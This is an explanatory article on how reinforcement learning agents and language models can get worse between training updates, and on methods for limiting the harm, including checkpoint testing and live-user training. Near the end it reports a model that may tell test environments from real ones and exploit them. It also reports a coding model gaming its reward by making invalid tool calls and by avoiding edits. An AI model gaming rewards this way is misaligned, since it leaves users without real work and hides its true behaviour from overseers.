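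Prinster and colleagues stress that their guarantee holds on average over contexts and data sets. It doesn't show that an action is safe for a particular user. The method also can't allow an action that the reference policy never takes, because β times a probability of zero is zero.

### When the starting information is wrong

All these methods need some safety information before the agent's first episode.

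| Method | What the operator must supply | What can happen if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| StepMix | A baseline policy worth more than the minimum | The baseline itself falls short |
| MA-OPS | A baseline policy and a bound on its cost, with some slack | The mixture exceeds the limit |
| SOOPER | A prior policy that is safe in all plausible environments, and bounds on smoothness | The agent falls back too late, or the fallback is unsafe |
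| CoLSafe-MDP | Safe starting states, known transitions and the constant L | The agent certifies an unsafe state and enters it |
| Conformal policy control | A reference policy within the tolerance, and contexts that don't change | Old data understate the risk |

For example, if the road is really worth 0.5 instead of 0.6, every episode on it violates the minimum of 0.54. The agent will eventually collect enough data on the road to detect the error. An error in L can be harder to detect in time. If L is really 0.16 instead of 0.08, the cell three steps away could have a safety value of −0.23, and the agent may find this out only by entering it.

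Too little slack causes a different problem. If the minimum were 0.6, the value of the road, the agent would stay on the road forever without violating the constraint, just as it would under the budget method with α = 0.

An operator without a safe policy may be able to derive one from logged data. Li and colleagues prove that StepMix keeps its guarantee if the log contains on the order of H⁵SA/κ² episodes from a safe policy, where κ is now half the difference between that policy's value and V_min. For 100 states, 10 actions, 20 steps and κ = 1, this is about 3 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

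Without such a log, the agent may have to break the constraint to learn how to satisfy it. The algorithm in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) begins with an estimation phase in which any episode may be unsafe, and guarantees zero violations only after that phase.

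## Intermediate policies in deep reinforcement learning and language model training

Most of the guarantees so far depend on knowing how wrong an estimate could be. The simplest way to gauge this is to count how often the agent has tried each action in each state. In large problems, nearly all of these counts are zero. A walking robot almost never returns to exactly the same position, and a language model rarely processes the same conversation twice.

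Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network, a function with up to billions of adjustable numbers called weights, to choose actions or estimate their value. The network gives an output even in states the agent has never visited, but usually without a valid confidence set around it. For example, SOOPER's practical version estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between several networks, which may all be wrong in the same way.

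The network uses the same weights for every state, so an update that corrects the policy in the states the agent has just visited can also change it in many others. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) measured this effect on Atari video games for DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action. A single update typically changed the preferred action in about 10% of all states.

### Improving a policy in small steps

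Without a confidence set, one can still try to make each policy at least as good as the one before. Policy iteration computes the value of every action under the current policy and then switches to the best action in every state. The new policy is never worse if these values are exact, but it can be much worse if they are estimated, as Kakade and Langford (2002) explain in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. If the estimates are wrong by up to e, the policy's value can fall by up to 2γe/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and values are scaled to lie between 0 and the largest reward R. For γ = 0.99 and R = 1, an error of 0.005 could lower the value by 0.99, almost the full range.

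In their alternative, conservative policy iteration, the new policy at each step follows a candidate policy with a small probability w and the old policy otherwise.

Suppose an agent goes left or right at each of two steps in an episode. Two lefts earn 0.5, one left and one right earn 1, and two rights earn nothing. The current policy always goes left. Going right at either step alone would add 0.5, so the candidate policy goes right at both. If the agent goes right with probability w at each step, the value estimated from the current policy's data is 0.5 + w, but the true value is 0.5 + w − 1.5w². The true value peaks at 0.67 when w = 1/3, returns to 0.5 when w = 2/3 and falls to zero when w = 1.

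The prediction fails because the current policy never visits the state reached by first moving right. The new policy reaches it with probability w and then makes the wrong move with probability w, so the error is proportional to w². For small w, the predicted improvement is larger than the error.

Kakade and Langford prove that, in general,

new value − old value ≥ (w / (1 − γ)) · (G − 2wγM / (1 − γ(1 − w))).

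G is the average advantage of the candidate's actions over the current policy's, in the states that the current policy visits. M is the largest size of this advantage, positive or negative, in any state. If w = (1 − γ)G/(4R), the value rises by at least G²/(8R). For γ = 0.99, R = 1 and G = 0.1, the agent would follow the candidate once in 4,000 steps, and the value would be guaranteed to rise by at least 0.00125.

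The theorem also measures value from starting states that the operator chooses. Kakade and Langford recommend choosing a broad range of states as a substitute for exploration, but a policy that improves on average over this range can perform worse from the real starting state.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) extend the argument in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* to new policies that are not mixtures. Let TV be the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies in any state, meaning half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. Then

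new value ≥ predicted value − (4γM / (1 − γ)²) · TV²,

where M is now the largest advantage of any single action, in absolute terms, and values are no longer rescaled. An algorithm that maximises the right-hand side never gets worse, because keeping the old policy would make that side equal to the old value.

The theorem can guarantee an improvement only for very small steps. For γ = 0.99 and M = 1, the penalty is 39,600 · TV² and the predicted improvement is at most 200 · TV, so the improvement can exceed the penalty only if TV is below about 0.005.

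### Where practical algorithms depart from the theory

The practical algorithm that Schulman and colleagues derive from this theorem, TRPO, takes larger steps. It differs from the theory in the following ways:

- It replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on how far the policy may move in one update.
- It limits the average change over the visited states instead of the largest change in any state.
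- It estimates the advantages from samples, whereas the theorem assumes exact values.

Schulman and colleagues found that TRPO still tends to improve steadily, but the theorem no longer guarantees improvement. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) shows that a suitable limit on the average change in the policy bounds how much value one update can lose. This is weaker than a guarantee of improvement, and the proof still uses exact advantages.

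PPO, a simpler successor, is now the standard algorithm for language models. It uses only the probability of the action the agent took, and typically stops pushing that probability further once it has changed by about 20% of its old value. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that this relative change is a poor measure of how much the policy has changed. A fall in an action's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 is within the 20% limit but moves 0.19 of the total probability, while a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 far exceeds the limit but moves only about 0.01.

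Research on exact guarantees continues. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) presents a variant of policy iteration that can be built into DQN and similar algorithms. In classical control tasks, this variant kept its lower-bound guarantee and did at least as well as the comparison methods.

Even guaranteed monotonic improvement would not be enough for every operator. It only requires each policy to be at least as good as the previous one, so the first policy can be terrible and many later ones only slightly better. A greedy agent that always takes the road in the road-and-corridor example also meets this requirement, since its value never falls.

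### Measured drops between policies

Performance can drop because the agent explores by deliberately trying something uncertain, or because optimisation is unstable and an update meant to improve the policy damages it. To isolate the second cause, researchers switch off random actions before they measure the updated policy.

For *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (2023), Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues saved 600 policies from training runs of three popular algorithms on a simulated four-legged robot. They made 1,000 copies of each policy, updated each copy once with a different batch of data, and ran the updated copies without random actions. For many of the 600 policies, up to roughly 10% of the updated copies had returns below half the most common value.

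The failures were sudden. In a walking task, a policy damaged by an update typically moved almost exactly like a successful one until it misstepped and fell. In a running task, it got stuck in a position that earned little reward and only sometimes recovered. Two policies with the same average return could differ greatly in how often an update made them fail, so a high average return doesn't show that the next policy will avoid failure.

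Rahn and colleagues also tested a way to reject bad updates. Before accepting an update, the algorithm makes many trial updates from the new policy and checks that the worst results are not clearly worse than before. This made policies more stable within 40 updates. But the algorithm has to run the failing policies to find them, so the method suits a simulator better than a real robot.

Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) repeated this kind of measurement for PPO in *Moments Matter*, again with exploration switched off. They compared the rejection method with one that discourages actions whose estimated returns include extreme outcomes. The table shows the standard deviation of the return after a single update, averaged over ten training runs.

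| Simulated robot | PPO | Rejecting bad updates | Discouraging extreme outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 196 |

The new method reduced the spread by 75% on Walker2D but increased it by more than 50% on HalfCheetah. Jabs and colleagues suggest that PPO is already stable where its value estimates track the returns well, as they did on HalfCheetah.

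Some drops are permanent. *Zero Collapse* (2026) uses a simulated auction in which the reward jumps abruptly as the agent's behaviour changes. At one learning rate (the size of each update), all three runs of an actor-critic algorithm improved, then fell to almost no reward and stayed there. With a learning rate ten times higher, the runs collapsed much earlier. With a learning rate ten times lower, none collapsed within the experiment's 500 rounds, but they learned slowly.

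The two causes are not always separable. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* reports that accidental policy changes also help the agent explore. DQN could learn without the usual random actions of ε-greedy exploration, and reducing the accidental changes sometimes made performance worse.

### Exploration in language model training

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, an episode is usually one answer. The state is the prompt and the text generated so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. The reward often comes at the end, for example 1 for a correct solution to a maths problem and 0 otherwise.

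In GRPO, a common variant of PPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt. The algorithm then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Exploration comes from variation among the sampled answers. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 answers has a 15% chance of containing a correct one. If it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, the chance is only 1.6%. When all 16 answers fail, their rewards all equal the average, so the model learns nothing from them.

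Researchers measure variety by entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each possible choice. Two equally likely choices have an entropy of 0.69, which falls to 0.06 if one of them has a probability of 99%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a catalogue of training failures, describes runs in which entropy falls from 0.4 to below 0.05 and the model writes identical answers. It calls this loss of exploration the most common way runs fail.

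One reason is that the successful approach the model samples most often also gets the most reinforcement, which makes the model sample it even more. *EEPO* (2025) proposes this explanation after finding that entropy fell sharply within the first few steps of GRPO on maths problems, despite a bonus for keeping it high.

PPO's limit on updates adds to the problem. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.8 can rise to 0.96 in one update, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. A common remedy is to raise the upper limit to 28%. Qi and colleagues got the best results by removing both the upper and lower limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but hardly sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit made learning faster at first, but entropy then collapsed.

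### Collapse from unstable updates

A language model can also collapse because of a few harmful updates. One cause of these updates is that developers often use one program to generate answers and another to compute updates. The two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights, so the algorithm miscalculates how far the policy has moved.

Qi and colleagues studied this with 1,460 maths problems that a small model could already solve some of the time, so a stable algorithm should eventually solve all of them. Algorithms without a limit on policy changes improved and then collapsed, even with very small learning rates. The collapse was caused by at most 0.5% of the updates, those that penalised a wrong answer by lowering a token's probability by more than 0.5. Blocking just these updates kept training stable, but blocking only reductions above 0.8 did not.

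The proposed method limits the change in a token's probability instead of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. It stayed stable in five larger experiments in which the older methods often became unstable or collapsed. These results are good evidence for the method, but they don't guarantee anything about the next update.

The improvement theorem is of little use for answers this long. For an answer of T tokens with a reward between 0 and 1, the penalty becomes 2T(T − 1) · TV². *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 4,096 tokens and a TV of 0.005, where the penalty is 839, although expected reward can change by at most 1. The paper derives much tighter bounds, but the best one for this example is 4.1, which is still above 1 and therefore guarantees nothing.

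A model's answers can become more varied for a time as it collapses. In *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), the rate at which a model produced new kinds of answers rose sharply when its accuracy fell or soon after, so the rise would not have warned the developers in time. After that, the answers were degenerate and the rate dropped. Models that were better at maths to begin with collapsed later.

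Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, can also differ when training doesn't collapse. *RLoop* (2025) compared which problems successive checkpoints could solve. Later checkpoints solved some problems that earlier ones couldn't, but failed on some that earlier ones had solved. The gains outweighed the losses early in training, but later the two were roughly equal. A steady average score can therefore hide large changes for particular users.

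### Testing checkpoints before release

Developers usually protect users by letting the model explore in training environments, testing several checkpoints and releasing one, so bad intermediate policies never reach the public. This protection is strong and doesn't require any theorem about the learning algorithm, but it depends on tests that can tell good checkpoints from bad ones.

The training reward may not identify a good checkpoint. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a language model trained in successive rounds, whose training reward rose from 0.24 to 0.66 while its scores on outside tests collapsed. The checkpoint with the highest reward was one of the worst.

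Prediction errors can be just as misleading. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) studies agents that learn a model of their environment. Five of eight runs with identical code collapsed, while their prediction error on held-out data kept falling. In a group of runs compared in detail, the one with the highest prediction error late in training had by far the best return. One configuration collapsed on one type of graphics card but not on another.

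Running the checkpoints on realistic tasks is more reliable, but the best of many scores is biased upward. If 20 checkpoints each solve exactly half of all problems, and the developer tests each on a different set of 200, the best score will be about 57% on average. Testing that checkpoint again on new problems removes this bias.

Detecting rare failures requires a very large number of tests. If a checkpoint passes all of 1,000 tests, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million conversations.

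The test results also apply only if the model behaves the same way after release. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who leads research on a coding model at the software company Cursor, says that a model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one. It may then use tricks to earn more reward there. More tests in the same environment wouldn't reveal how such a model behaves with real users.

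### Learning from live users

Some companies continue training after release and use the reactions of real users as rewards. Each new checkpoint is then an intermediate policy that reaches people. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor does this in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Composer is a model that writes and edits code. In each cycle, the company:

1. collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint;
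2. turns the users' responses into rewards;
3. updates the model's weights;
4. tests the new checkpoint for significant drops in performance;
5. releases it if the results are good.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. The company tests each checkpoint because, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, an update can make the model worse in unexpected ways. Unlike a policy certificate, a good test result doesn't prove a bound on how bad the next policy could be. One release every five hours would add up to about 1,750 a year. If 1% of them were harmful and passed the tests, users would encounter about 17 harmful checkpoints a year.

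In a comparison between groups of users, the updated model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Live training also avoids simulating users, which is harder than simulating a computer.

However, the model can learn to exploit flaws in the reward. Composer sometimes has to call tools, for example to read a file. The company originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so the model learned to avoid a negative reward by making an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task. The company fixed this by counting such calls as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The company noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

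Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to hide, and that each attempt works like a bug report. This is plausible for problems that users notice quickly. But the report comes only after the bad behaviour has reached a user, and some problems take longer to appear. If a user discovers a security flaw three weeks after accepting an edit, the company may already have released 100 newer checkpoints.

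Small losses could also add up if the company compared each checkpoint only with the one before. If every release were 0.1% worse than the last, which is too little for most tests to detect, performance would be 39% lower after 500 releases. The company would detect this decline if it also compared each new checkpoint with a fixed older one.

An operator can also limit who receives new policies. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, part of the documentation for the reinforcement learning software framework RLinf, suggests starting with users who opt in to experiments with new models.

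### Letting volunteers explore

In *Tiered Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Huang, Zhao and colleagues analyse such an arrangement mathematically. They divide users into a group that accepts the risks of exploration and a group that doesn't. The first group might consist of paid testers, patients who volunteer for a new treatment or users of a free service. In each round, one user from each group arrives. The user from the first group gets a policy from a standard learning algorithm, such as an optimistic one. The other user gets the policy with the highest cautious (low) estimate of its value, based on the first group's data.

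In the certificate example, the standard drug's success probability was between 0.457 and 0.543, and the new drug's was between 0.052 and 0.548. A volunteer would get the new drug because its upper limit is higher, and a cautious patient would get the standard drug because its lower limit is higher. If the new drug's observed success rate later settled at 60%, its lower limit would pass 0.457 after a total of 91 uses, and cautious patients would then get it too.

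In the worst case, this separation doesn't reduce the order of the cautious group's regret. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any pair of algorithms, there are MDPs in which this group's regret over K episodes is at least of order √(H³SAK), as in ordinary learning. This holds even if the volunteers give up all their own reward to collect the best possible data. The differences between actions in these MDPs are too small to detect reliably within K episodes.

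The result is much better on a fixed problem where every suboptimal action is worse than the best by at least some amount g, which the agent doesn't need to know. The cautious group's expected regret then stays below a fixed limit however many episodes follow, although the volunteers' regret still grows as ln K, as it must for any good online algorithm.

This works because a good learning algorithm uses the best policy most of the time, so it quickly gathers data on that policy and the policy's lower estimate approaches its true value. A worse policy can then rank above it only if the estimates are wrong. The algorithm makes such errors less likely over time. Their probability in round k is at most 1/k^a for some a above 1, so the expected number of errors is finite.

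For bandits, this avoids the conflict described earlier between sublinear expected regret and a finite number of mistakes. The volunteers keep retrying options that look bad, and the cautious users experience only a finite number of mistakes on average.

The fixed limit can be large because it grows roughly as 1/g² in MDPs. It is larger still if several policies are equally good and some rarely visit important states. The limit also applies to the total, so an early cautious user can still get a bad policy. A hospital would need an established treatment to fall back on until the volunteers had supplied enough data.

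The theorem also assumes that both groups respond in the same way. Volunteers for a medical trial may be younger or more seriously ill than other patients, and people who opt in to new software may be more skilled at spotting its errors. A policy that works well for them could then be worse for everyone else. The cautious policy also depends on reliable lower estimates, which neural networks, including language models, usually can't provide.
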